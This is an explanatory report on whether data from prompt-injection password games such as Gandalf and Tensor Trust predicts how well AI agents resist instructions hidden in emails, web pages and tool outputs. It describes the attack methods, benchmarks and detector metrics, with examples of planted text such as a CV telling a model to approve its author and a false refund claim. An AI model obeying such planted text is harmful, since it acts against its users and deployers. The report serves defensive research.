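# Do Prompt-Injection Games Predict the Security of AI Agents? Direct Attacks in Password Games Compared with Instructions Hidden in Emails, Web Pages and Tool Outputs

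## Password games, agents and the two kinds of prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model act against the intent of whoever deployed it or is using it. The term dates from 2022, when developers had started to paste outside text into their own prompts. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, now ranks it first among risks to applications built on language models.

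Much of the public evidence about prompt injection comes from password games, in which players try to make a model reveal or bypass a secret that its instructions tell it to guard. Firms mostly worry about agents, which are language models run in a loop that call tools such as email search or a web browser, read the results and take further steps. An attacker may never type anything to the agent directly, and can instead leave instructions in an email or web page for it to read. Developers use the hundreds of thousands of attacks recorded in the games to train and test defences. It is an open question whether a good score against these attacks is any guide to an agent's security, and the answer depends partly on how a model takes in text.

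### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes how applications usually build this input. A developer writes a prompt p, such as a request for a short summary. The software fetches some data d, such as an article, appends it to p, sometimes after a marker, and sends the joined string to the model. If d contains a sentence that reads like a command, the model may carry it out, with or without the marker.

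Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. They prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and does not separate data from instructions. He concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should plan for some of it to succeed.

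*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that current models divide their input into roles (system, user, assistant, tool), each of which is supposed to carry a different authority. The system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, outranks the user's messages. The model should treat tool output, the text that a search or a browser returns, as information and never as instructions. But models learn this ranking in training, and no mechanism enforces it.

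Ye and colleagues tested how reliably role labels determine which role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output. For three of the models, the classifier put the probability that this was user text at 79% to 88% on average. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. The link between confusion and attack success is a correlation, but it fits the view that models identify the source of a text largely by its style. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack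 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but do not create a hard security boundary.

The two kinds of prompt injection differ in the role of the attacker's text. In a **direct injection**, the attacker types the text himself and is "viewed by the LLM as the user" (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, *Breaking Agent Backbones*, 2025). In an **indirect injection**, the attacker places the text in outside content, such as a website, a document or a tool's description, which the model reads while serving someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system can still carry out the attack by hiding a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him.

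Researchers define "prompt injection" in different ways. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "prompt attacks" because some researchers reserve "prompt injection" for the indirect kind. Jacob and colleagues come close to this narrower usage. They count ordinary chat messages as free of injection by definition, arguing that users are unlikely to attack themselves and that a plain chatbot has no application prompt to subvert. The same typed message can therefore count as an attack in one dataset and as harmless in another, so a detector's score depends on which definition the tester chose.

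### The games and what they left behind

Gandalf is a password game that the Zurich security company Lakera put online in May 2023. The system prompt contains a password. The player types messages, reads the replies, and enters a guess in a separate box. A correct guess opens the next level, which has a stronger defence. By early 2025, Pfister and colleagues at Lakera had counted more than a million players and over 40 million prompts and guesses.

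A randomised research version of the game ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The software assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three settings: a general chatbot, a chatbot restricted to one topic, or a summariser. The first of the six levels had no defence, and the second added a short instruction not to reveal the password. The next three levels came in random order, and each used a different defence: a filter for certain words, a second model call that checked the exchange, or a much longer instruction. The last level combined all of these defences, and only 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who tried it got through, depending on the setting. In total, 15,448 players submitted 279,675 prompts.

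The summariser setting, which Pfister and colleagues designed to mimic an indirect injection, is the closest Gandalf comes to one. The software wraps whatever the player submits in a request for a summary, so the model should treat it as text to summarise. Players solved 1.0 to 1.3 levels on average in this setting, compared with 1.5 to 1.95 with the general chatbot. This does not show that indirect injection is harder, because the summariser also had different filters and different worked examples in its prompt, and Pfister and colleagues attribute the gap to its narrower task. The player's text also still arrived in the user's message, not as tool output. Pfister and colleagues' threat model covers only direct attacks, and they say password extraction is too narrow a domain to support conclusions about applications in general.

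Mosscap is a Gandalf spin-off that Lakera (2023) built for DEF CON 31, a hacker conference held in August 2023. According to Lakera's *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap*, the company developed it with the conference's AI Village and planned from the start to release the data for research. The Mosscap dataset has about 279,000 rows and is part of Lakera's *Gandalf* collection on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. The randomised Gandalf experiment has almost exactly the same number of prompts, but it is a separate dataset, and the two were collected more than a year apart. The Hugging Face collection also holds two much smaller Gandalf sets, of about 1,000 and 140 rows.

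In *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), players write the defences as well as the attacks. Each player has an account in a simulated bank and protects it with an opening text, a secret access code and a closing text. The software joins these in order, and the model must answer "access granted" when the middle text is the correct code. An attacker, who sees none of the three, submits other text in place of the code. If the model grants access, the attacker takes a share of the defender's balance; if it refuses, the defender earns a little. Because the model must accept the correct code, a defence that refuses everything is useless. In this respect, the game is closer to a real application than one in which the model could stay silent.

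The version that Toyer and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024 contains 563,349 attacks, of which 294,680 are distinct, and 118,377 defences. They also made two test sets from it. One has 569 attacks that try to extract the access code, and the other has 775 that try to gain access without it. Both come from the first 127,000 attacks only, all of them against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both went through a strong filter: an attack stayed in only if it fooled at least two of three reference models. A model's score on these sets is therefore a score against attacks already known to work on its contemporaries of 2023. (Toyer and colleagues also tried some of the players' strategies on real applications.)

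HackAPrompt is often mentioned alongside these games, although only one of its ten challenges, the second, asked for a hidden key. The other nine asked players to make the model output one fixed phrase. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) ran the contest in May and June 2023, with $37,500 in prizes, and describe it in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts, choosing among three models. They solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the last, which allowed only emojis.

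The contest also shows that direct and indirect injection can be hard to tell apart. Each challenge was a template for an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and the player's text took the place of that sentence. The template and the player's text therefore correspond to the p and d of an application. Schulhoff and colleagues nevertheless class all the prompts as direct injections, because the players put their text straight into the prompt. Jacob and colleagues include HackAPrompt among the attacks in their benchmark for indirect injection. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that a benchmark labelled "indirect injection" may contain attacks that were never placed in an email or a web page.

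Later games follow the same pattern with variations. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest about guarding a secret, with 44 accepted defences and 137,063 attack chats. Lakera has since released Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game with agent scenarios.

### From game records to detectors

A detector is a separate classifier that checks text before it reaches the model and flags suspected injections. Building one requires many examples of both attacks and harmless text, but real attacks on companies rarely become public. The games provided a large, free supply of attacks by people who were really trying to get the password, each labeled by whether it succeeded.

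Developers quickly began using data from prompt-injection games. Shaheer, Hamid and Faruk (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, trained several kinds of classifier on a dataset they built from HackAPrompt's practice area. Protect AI, a security company, trained a widely used open detector specifically on direct injections, according to *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025). Game data is also used to evaluate detectors. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains and evaluates them on 18 pooled datasets with about 105,000 samples, including Mosscap and a small Gandalf set. It counts the Gandalf samples as part of Mosscap because both games used identical system prompts to protect the password.

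There are two reasons to be somewhat wary of this practice. First, many detectors have appeared as downloadable models rather than as research papers, according to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), so it can be hard to find out what they were trained on. Second, the label records whether an attempt succeeded, but a detector has to learn what an attempt looks like, and most attempts in a game fail. A developer who instead marks every line of a game's record as an attack will include some junk. Schulhoff and colleagues found duplicate entries in their data, as well as random words or characters that players had typed to see what would happen.

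### Where outside text enters an agent

Toyer and colleagues give a simple example of an application that puts outside text in its prompt. An email search tool pastes the user's last 100 emails into a prompt, adds the search query, and asks the model for the three best matches. If a spammer sent one of those emails, the spammer's text is in the prompt. The tool calls the model only once and gets back a list, so the spammer can at most distort that list.

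An agent calls its model several times, in a loop described by Bazinska and colleagues. At step t, the model m receives a context C<sub>t</sub>, which contains the conversation so far and the descriptions of the available tools. It returns an output O<sub>t</sub> = m(C<sub>t</sub>), which may be text, a tool call or both. Ordinary software then runs any tool call and builds the next context, C<sub>t+1</sub>, from the output and the old context. The loop ends when the model finishes or reaches a step limit.

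Suppose a user asks an email agent to find the message from her dentist and confirm Thursday's appointment.

1. The first context holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and her request. The model calls the search tool.
2. The software adds the search results: senders, subject lines and the opening words of a few messages. **Outside text enters here.** Anyone who knows her address could have written one of those subject lines. The model picks a message and calls the tool that opens it.
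3. The software adds the full message. **Outside text enters again**, and there is more of it, including the signature, the footer and any earlier emails quoted below. The model writes a reply and calls the tool that sends it.
4. The mail system's confirmation comes back, and the model tells the user that the appointment is confirmed.

The model stores nothing between calls, so the software passes the whole context each time. A subject line that entered at step 2 is still there at step 3, when the model generates a message and chooses its recipient. The user has typed only one harmless sentence, so a detector that checks only her messages would find nothing. To be useful, it must check each tool output before the software adds it to the context. Jacob and colleagues mention an email agent as an example of the danger, but their benchmark leaves out tool calls and longer conversations.

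### What the scores count

The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on which attempts are counted. In the HackAPrompt contest, 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts from the practice area, where people experimented, succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts that contestants submitted for scoring. Pooling the two sets gives about 13%. All three rates are correct, but none can be treated as the models' overall vulnerability.

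The success rate also changes when it is counted by player instead of by prompt. Pfister and colleagues measure the share of sessions in which the attacker never succeeds. A session is one player's attempts at one level, and averages nearly eight prompts. A player who fails seven times and then gets the password has a success rate of 12.5% per prompt and 100% per session. The rate per session is more useful to a defender if attackers can keep trying. With an indirect injection, it is often unclear how many tries the attacker gets or whether he learns that one has failed.

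A detector is measured by two rates: the share of injections it catches and its **false-positive rate**, the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. Most detectors give each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless texts, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. To measure **detection at 1% false positives**, the tester sets the threshold at the score that 1% of the harmless texts exceed, then reports the share of injections that score above it. The result still depends on which harmless texts the tester uses. Pfister and colleagues ran their defences on ordinary chat requests and on 60 legitimate requests that they had written to look suspicious, and most defences blocked very different shares of the two sets.

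Even a low false-positive rate can stop many harmless tasks, because a detector may check several tool outputs in a single task. Suppose a task has ten harmless tool outputs, any alarm stops the task, and the detector's errors are independent. With a false-positive rate f, the task finishes with probability (1 − f)<sup>10</sup>. A 5% rate therefore stops about 40% of tasks that contain no attack, and a 1% rate stops about 10%.

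| False-positive rate | Tasks stopped, 1 output | Tasks stopped, 10 outputs | Tasks stopped, 50 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but probably too pessimistic. A detector that wrongly flags one newsletter will tend to flag the next one from the same sender, so false alarms will be concentrated in some tasks. The rates themselves are not pessimistic. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, the highest-scoring general model that was asked to act as a detector flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If errors were independent, that rate would stop more than three-quarters of tasks that involve reading ten harmless pages. A small detector trained for the purpose flagged between 1.35% and 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the test, which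 would stop between 13% and 54% of those tasks.

The second calculation estimates what share of a detector's alarms are real. Suppose that one tool output in 1,000 contains an injection, and that a detector catches 80% of injections with a 1% false positive rate, again with independent errors. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 contain injections, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. Of the 1,079 alarms, about 7% are real. Reviewers will see about twelve false alarms for each real one, and may well stop checking them.

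The ratio is this poor because attacks are so rare. Jacob and colleagues call this the base-rate problem, and they set their thresholds at 0.1% false positives because of it. At that setting, their own detector caught 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%. With one injection in 1,000 outputs, about 40% of their detector's alarms would be real, compared with about 9% of PromptGuard's. Keeping false positives this low means that even the better detector misses about a third of the injections.

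The one-in-1,000 figure is an illustration, and the rate of injections could be far higher in a mailbox that someone has deliberately targeted. The detector in the example is still useful, since about one in 5,000 of the outputs it lets pass contains an injection, compared with one in 1,000 of all outputs. That fivefold reduction depends on the detector catching 80% of the injections that reach this particular agent, and a detection rate measured on game attacks may not hold for those injections.

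## The case that game attacks are a useful stand-in

The researchers who built the games think their data is relevant to real applications. Toyer and colleagues describe robustness on their benchmarks as "a prerequisite to robustness in the context of more complex applications". They accept that most applications are more complicated than Tensor Trust, but a model that fails the simple test is unlikely to be trustworthy on a harder one. Lakera goes further, saying that what it learned from years of Gandalf play directly powers the detector it sells, though it has a commercial interest in that claim.

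### A shared weakness

A model's input has no hard boundary between instructions and data. Whether attackers type their text directly or plant it in a document, they have to make the model treat it as an instruction it should obey. If that is the hard part of an attack, a game in which thousands of people practise it is a sensible place to study it.

Two experiments and a correlation provide good evidence that direct and indirect injections share a cause, though either could have other causes as well. Toyer and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 random samples from one of their benchmarks, assigning the system and user labels in five different ways. The model resisted between 19% and 31% of the attacks, so the labels made little difference. Ye and colleagues placed one type of attack in both user prompts and tool outputs, and it succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, compared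 with a baseline close to zero. They also found a correlation between role confusion and successful attacks on agents.

### More attacks than a laboratory could buy

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, reanalysed the full record of attacks in Tensor Trust. About three-quarters of the entries (415,644) were attacks on other players. In most of the rest, players were testing their own defences or trying things in a sandbox. The attacks on other players came from 3,244 people, and 7.9% of those attacks succeeded.

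A paid red team is much smaller. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OpenAI with 127 remote workers. On top of their base pay, the workers competed for a bounty, usually $510, on each combination of model and task. Multiplying the number of tasks by the average number of attempts gives about 34,000 attempts, roughly a twelfth of the number of attacks that Tensor Trust's unpaid players made on each other. Gandalf's players have spent a combined total of more than 25 years on the game.

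There are far fewer different ideas than attacks. Tensor Trust showed each player the full text of every attack on their account, and players copied what worked. Chen and colleagues found that, within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. Of the successful hijacks they analysed, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had earlier received from someone else. Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 distinct successful attacks by topic and found only 16 broad strategies, such as role-play and creative writing.

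The copying is partly realistic, since real attackers also copy what works. Defenders learned from the same records. When the owner of a broken account came back within a week, 78% of the breaches led to a changed defence. The success rate of similar attacks against that player then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. Few laboratory tests have attackers and defenders who both adjust like this.

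A game also makes it easy to tell whether an attack worked, since the software only has to check for a fixed phrase or a correct password. Deciding whether an email assistant has acted against its user's wishes may require a human judge, which Toyer and colleagues designed their game to avoid.

Checking whether an attack succeeded is harder in practice than it sounds. If a model grants access and then adds a lecture about using it responsibly, Tensor Trust counts the attack as failed, while the benchmark built from the game counts it as successful. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) reports one defect in Tensor Trust itself and three in a program that other researchers have used to run it. Replaying old prompts adds another difficulty, because no player is there to enter the password. When Pfister and colleagues resubmitted old Gandalf prompts to a newer model, GPT-4o, they found it hard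 to tell automatically which replies gave the password away, because a reply can disguise it.

### Tensor Trust's two benchmarks

Toyer and colleagues' two test sets cover **prompt extraction**, which aims to reveal the access code, and **prompt hijacking**, which gains access without the code. Both have parallels outside the game. Users extracted a secret codename from the instructions of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, and researchers combined hijacking and extraction to make the chatbot phish its users.

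Toyer and colleagues first removed near-duplicate defences and kept only those that accepted the correct code on at least two of three reference models, which cut 39,371 defences to 3,839. They then looked for attacks that might work more than once. For hijacking, they kept attacks that players had tried on more than one account and that had beaten at least one without containing the code. For extraction, they kept attacks that had either made the model print the code or come just before the attacker entered it correctly. This left 1,586 hijacking candidates and 2,326 extraction candidates. Finally, they paired attacks with defences at random, applied the two-out-of-three filter to the pairs, and removed unsuitable ones by hand.

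Each benchmark measures the robustness rate, which is the share of attacks that fail, and defence validity, which is the share of correct codes that the model accepts. The second score identifies models that simply refuse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a robustness of about 91% on Tensor Trust for a model that had learned to refuse 99% of unsafe requests, and attributes the score to that strictness.

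### Attacks that worked elsewhere

Toyer and colleagues tested these attacks, all written against GPT-3.5 Turbo, on nine models, including six that were not used in the filtering. The results for those six are dated, since the models are all from 2023, but they are the original evidence that attacks written against one model work on others.

| Model (2023) | Hijacking attacks that succeeded | Extraction attacks that succeeded | Correct codes accepted (hijacking set) |
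| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 31% | 82% |
| Claude 2.0 | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 50% | 82% | 45% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 51% | 70% | 27% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 34% | 55% | 19% |
| Code Llama 34B | 59% | 67% | 64% |

These rates overstate how well a typical game attack transfers, because the filter had already removed attacks that worked on only one reference model. Still, they show that an attack that fools two models will often fool a third from another company. The smallest Llama model looks fairly robust to hijacking, but it also rejected four out of five correct codes.

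Tensor Trust attacks still work against some later models. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also tested an unmodified Llama 3.1, an open model, which resisted only 25.8% of the hijacking attacks and 16.7% of the extraction attacks. GPT-5-Mini did far better in Guo and colleagues' tests, resisting 76% to 86% of Tensor Trust attacks depending on which roles carried the conflicting instructions.

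Toyer and colleagues also tried some of the players' strategies on real products in September 2023. They tested four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Bing Chat) and one writing assistant, Notion AI. They counted results in only one test, which tried three attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard with ten phrasings of a request for a joke about a head of state. The chatbots normally refused that request. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots. The other two did no better than irrelevant text used as a control, even though all three attacks had been chosen because they showed promise on one phrasing. With further work by hand, Toyer and colleagues also got Bing Chat and Notion AI to give dangerous instructions that both refused to give when asked directly.

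This trial was informal, and the results for Bing Chat and Notion AI are single demonstrations with no record of how many attempts failed. More importantly, the attacks overcame the models' safety training rather than a deployer's instructions, and the researchers typed them in as users. Toyer and colleagues looked for applications on which to test prompt injection itself, but they could usually override the system prompts so easily that the players' more elaborate strategies were unnecessary. None of the tests hid an attack in content that the application would read for another user.

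Better support for the view comes from a training experiment. Guo and colleagues, who include Tensor Trust's lead author, trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks about as simple as a password game. Each task gives the model an instruction to follow, such as guarding a PIN or replying in a fixed format, and a short program checks the reply. In training, a second model wrote attacks and revised them after seeing which ones failed. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 0.44 to 1.00 on OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, which include attempts to make an agent send malicious emails. On a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, the score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

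So training on simple, checkable conflicts can protect an agent from at least some hidden instructions. This is probably the best evidence that the games test something relevant to agent security, but it supports game-like tasks more than game records, because the training attacks came from a model that kept adjusting to its target.

Attack strategies can also transfer between agent tasks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that attacks people wrote against an email assistant succeeded 37% of the time against a coding agent. Lakera has moved its own game toward agent tasks with Agent Breaker, which has ten mock applications. Players attack some of them through a document or a tool's description. The attacks in Bazinska and colleagues' b3 benchmark came from this game.

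### Counting the cost to ordinary users

Pfister and colleagues used Gandalf to study a problem that an attack success rate leaves out, which is the harm a defence does to legitimate users. Their framework, D-SEC (short for Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), treats attackers and users as separate groups and gives each defence a single value:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Here Q measures security as the share of attackers who never succeed, and R measures usefulness as the share of ordinary sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much weight users should get.

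They applied this to the word filter, the second model call and the long instruction, which are the three separate defences in the game's middle levels. For attacks, they took the last prompt of each session in two of the game's settings and dropped those that a short instruction had already stopped. For users, they took their 60 legitimate requests written to look suspicious. Under a strict rule, which blocks a prompt if any one defence flags it, Q is 0.87 and R is 0.62. Under a permissive rule, which blocks only if all three flag it, Q is 0.15 and R is 0.99. With equal weights, the strict rule scores 0.75, the permissive rule 0.57, and a rule in between 0.79. The strict and permissive rules tie at a λ of about 0.66, so a developer who gives users more than about two-thirds of the weight should prefer the permissive rule to the strict one.

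A defense can harm users without blocking their requests. GPT-4's answers to harmless requests were typically about 15% shorter with the long protective instruction than without it, a change that a developer who looked only at false positives would miss.

The framework would apply equally well to an agent, given attacks and harmless tasks from that agent. The Gandalf numbers are harder to reuse because a player reads each reply and adjusts the next prompt, while a static attack set keeps only the prompts. When Pfister and colleagues replayed prompts on GPT-4o, they noted that this lost the game's adaptive, multi-turn character. They also found that a rule ending the session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the winning sessions in which the last prompt had got past all three defences. A test that scores each prompt separately could not measure that defence.

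### Strategies and scores

Most of the evidence for this view shows that the kinds of attack players found in a game also work on other models or products. But developers who test a defence on game data usually need the defence's score to carry over. If it stops 90% of game attacks, they want it to stop about 90% of the injections that reach their agent, or at least to stop more of them than a defence that stops 70% of game attacks.

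An example shows why the first does not imply the second. A defence's score is the average of its block rates for each type of attack, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose a defence blocks 95% of one type and 20% of another. If the game's attacks are 90% the first type and 10% the second, the defence scores 87.5%. If an agent faces the same two types in proportions of 30% and 70%, the defence scores 42.5%, even though each type works as well against the agent as it did in the game.

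The b<sub>i</sub> can also change. Pfister and colleagues estimated the success rate of each broad category of attack, adjusting for the model and the level. Attempts to override earlier instructions succeeded about 50% of the time in the summariser setting, the one meant to mimic indirect injection, and about 20% of the time with the general chatbot.

Penman tests this more directly by scoring the same defences on Tensor Trust hijacking and on PIArena, a benchmark that plants instructions in passages a model retrieves to answer questions. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. "Repeated instruction" restates the task after the untrusted text, and "spotlighting" marks that text as data. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train the model to ignore planted instructions, while DefensiveTokens adds specially trained tokens to the prompt. The overlay, Penman's own method, marks untrusted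 text inside the model.

| Base model and defence | Tensor Trust hijacking | PIArena, HotpotQA and NQ questions | PIArena, SQuAD questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 35.3% | 53.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, repeated instruction | 25.8% | 42.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, spotlighting | 34.5% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SecAlign training | 26.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, overlay | 6.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
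| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 68.9% | 59.0% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DefensiveTokens | 36.5% | 3.0% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 43.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlay | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The repeated instruction and SecAlign training look equally good on Tensor Trust, but on the SQuAD passages one lets through 95% of attacks and the other none. The two kinds of score are still somewhat related, since the six Qwen defences that Penman found strongest on Tensor Trust all kept attack success on the SQuAD passages to 7% or less. In this comparison, a good game score was therefore an encouraging sign, but a mediocre one was of little use for predicting how a defence would do on the passages.

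Meta-SecAlign's results also count somewhat against the claim that robustness in the game is a prerequisite. The model failed on 43% of the hijacks and on at most 1% of the planted instructions. But the attacks were fixed, and planted instructions are much closer than hijacks to what its developers trained it on.

A good game score can also be misleading. Some detectors catch game attacks but miss injections in tool outputs, and models can show a similar gap. Before its extra training, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.99 on Guo and colleagues' Gandalf test and 0.44 on their internal agent test. Part of that gap may be due to difficulty, because the Gandalf prompts date from 2023 and the agent attacks came from an automated search for attacks that work. But a developer with only the Gandalf score would not have seen the problem. They would not have seen the fix either, because the Gandalf score stayed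 at 0.99 when training raised the agent score to 1.00.

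## The case that hidden instructions are a different problem

Early prompt injections mostly came from people attacking a chatbot they were using themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked "what if it is not the user prompting?" An attacker could leave text on a public web page or in a code repository and wait for someone else's application to fetch it, or email it to the victim. Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection.

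They tried it on Bing Chat, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and on mock applications that could search, read email and store notes. Planted text made Bing Chat give false summaries and recommend fraudulent links. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak (text meant to overcome a model's safety training), but followed such text when it came from a web page. Microsoft's filter apparently checked the conversation and ignored the pages, so a test with typed attacks, like those in the games, would not have shown whether the filter stopped planted ones. These were demonstrations on a 2023 product, without success rates.

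The case for treating hidden instructions separately rests on seven differences between the two settings.

| | Password game | Agent reading outside content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent speaker | The user | A sender, website or document |
| Attacker's goal | Obtain a secret or a fixed phrase | Cause an action or a false report |
| Surrounding text | Little or none | A long record, thread or page |
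| Harmless text | Rare | Nearly everything, including many requests |
| Feedback | A reply to every attempt | Often none |
| Who might notice | Nobody but the player | The user |
| Delivery | The model reads every message | The agent may never open the text |

A game's record leaves out most of what distinguishes one hidden instruction from another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies indirect injections along nine dimensions. Three depend mainly on the attack text, such as whether a person could understand it without decoding it. Three depend on the user's task, and three on the system, including which sources it trusts and whether it has a memory. A game's record includes the attack text, but there is no separate user task because the attacker is the user.

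### Who appears to be speaking

A player in a password game has a user's authority, so the model should do most of what the player asks but refuse to reveal the password. Text in an email doesn't have that authority. It can supply facts and even guidance for the agent's task, but it cannot authorise the agent to depart from it (*On Task, Off Track*, 2026). *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) makes the same point about web pages, whose authors control the content but have no authority over the agent.

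A model could learn one of these rules without the other. Meta-SecAlign looks like an example, because in Penman's tests it resisted planted instructions far better than it resisted Tensor Trust hijacks.

The rule about outside text is also harder to apply than it sounds, because an attack need not contain an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts planted text as an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer states in his evidence that the authorised refund is $1,074.99. He gives no instruction, but an agent that believes him pays out $175 too much. If the user had asked only what refund the buyer wanted, the agent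 would have been right to use the same sentence.

Zhang and colleagues, at Amazon, built 90 such cases and varied the planted text while keeping the harmful outcome fixed. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for text that pushed a new objective, but text that made a false claim about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Players in a password game also lie to the model, but they eventually have to get it to reveal the password, so a detector trained on their messages is unlikely to learn to recognise a false refund figure.

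### What the attacker wants

The defender in a password game knows exactly what the attacker wants, so Gandalf's word filter can search every reply for the password. An agent's developer has no such string to search for, because an attacker can do harm with the same tools the agent needs for its work.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which the harmful actions stayed close to the agent's task. In one scenario, an agent marks messages as read as part of sorting email, and the attacker wants it to do so for a message about a contract deadline. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the agent takes no wrong action, but its summary of a $500 invoice gives the total as $50. Defences that restrict an agent's tools do little about this kind of attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one such defence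 lowered attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because most of the attacks changed an amount or some wording in a tool call that the task already needed.

Stealing data is the agent attack that most resembles a password game, but it takes an extra step. The player of a game can read the model's reply, whereas an agent replies to its user. The attacker must therefore also get the agent to send the data out through a tool, which a game score doesn't measure.

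Success also varies a good deal between attacker goals, even with the same model. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five goals on an agent that ran a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, but it rarely completed a long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Because success rates can differ this much between two actions by one agent, the rate for revealing a password is a poor estimate of the rate for either.

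### The text around the attack

A message in a game is usually short and consists entirely of the attack. A tool output may be a calendar in YAML, a customer record in JSON or the HTML of a whole page, with the attack in one field. This caused a small problem for Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, when labelling test data from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Searching the tool outputs for the attack text was unreliable because the software had re-wrapped its lines when converting the data to YAML, so the model and the detector received a slightly different string from the one the attacker wrote.

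An email thread may also be too long for a detector to process at once, while a typical game message is short enough. The fifteen detectors that Liu tested process between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and most cut off anything longer.

A text's format can mislead a detector. One detector in Liu's study gave its highest possible attack score to a harmless record confirming a password change. Training data can encourage such errors. Of the 18 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier can do well by recognising a dataset's style. *INFUSE* (2026) also reports that safety classifiers built for chat transfer poorly to attacks planted in an agent's environment.

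Surrounding text can weaken an attack too. Greshake and colleagues found that their injections against code completion became much less effective inside larger applications.

### An inbox full of requests

Nearly every message in a password game is an attack, so the games supply almost no examples of harmless text. Pfister and colleagues had to find or write harmless examples separately, and they say such data should ideally come from the application being tested.

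An email agent might find a message in its inbox that reads "please send me the file". The right response depends on who sent the message and what the user has asked for.

| The user's request | A colleague sent the message | A stranger sent the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Summarise my inbox" | Mention it, send nothing | Mention it, send nothing |
| "Deal with my team's requests" | Send the file | Send nothing |

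The sentence is the same in all four cases, but the agent should send the file in only one of them. A detector that reads only the sentence must treat all four alike. If it flags the sentence, the agent fails to help the colleague and leaves an ordinary email out of the summary. If it lets the sentence through, it does nothing to stop the stranger.

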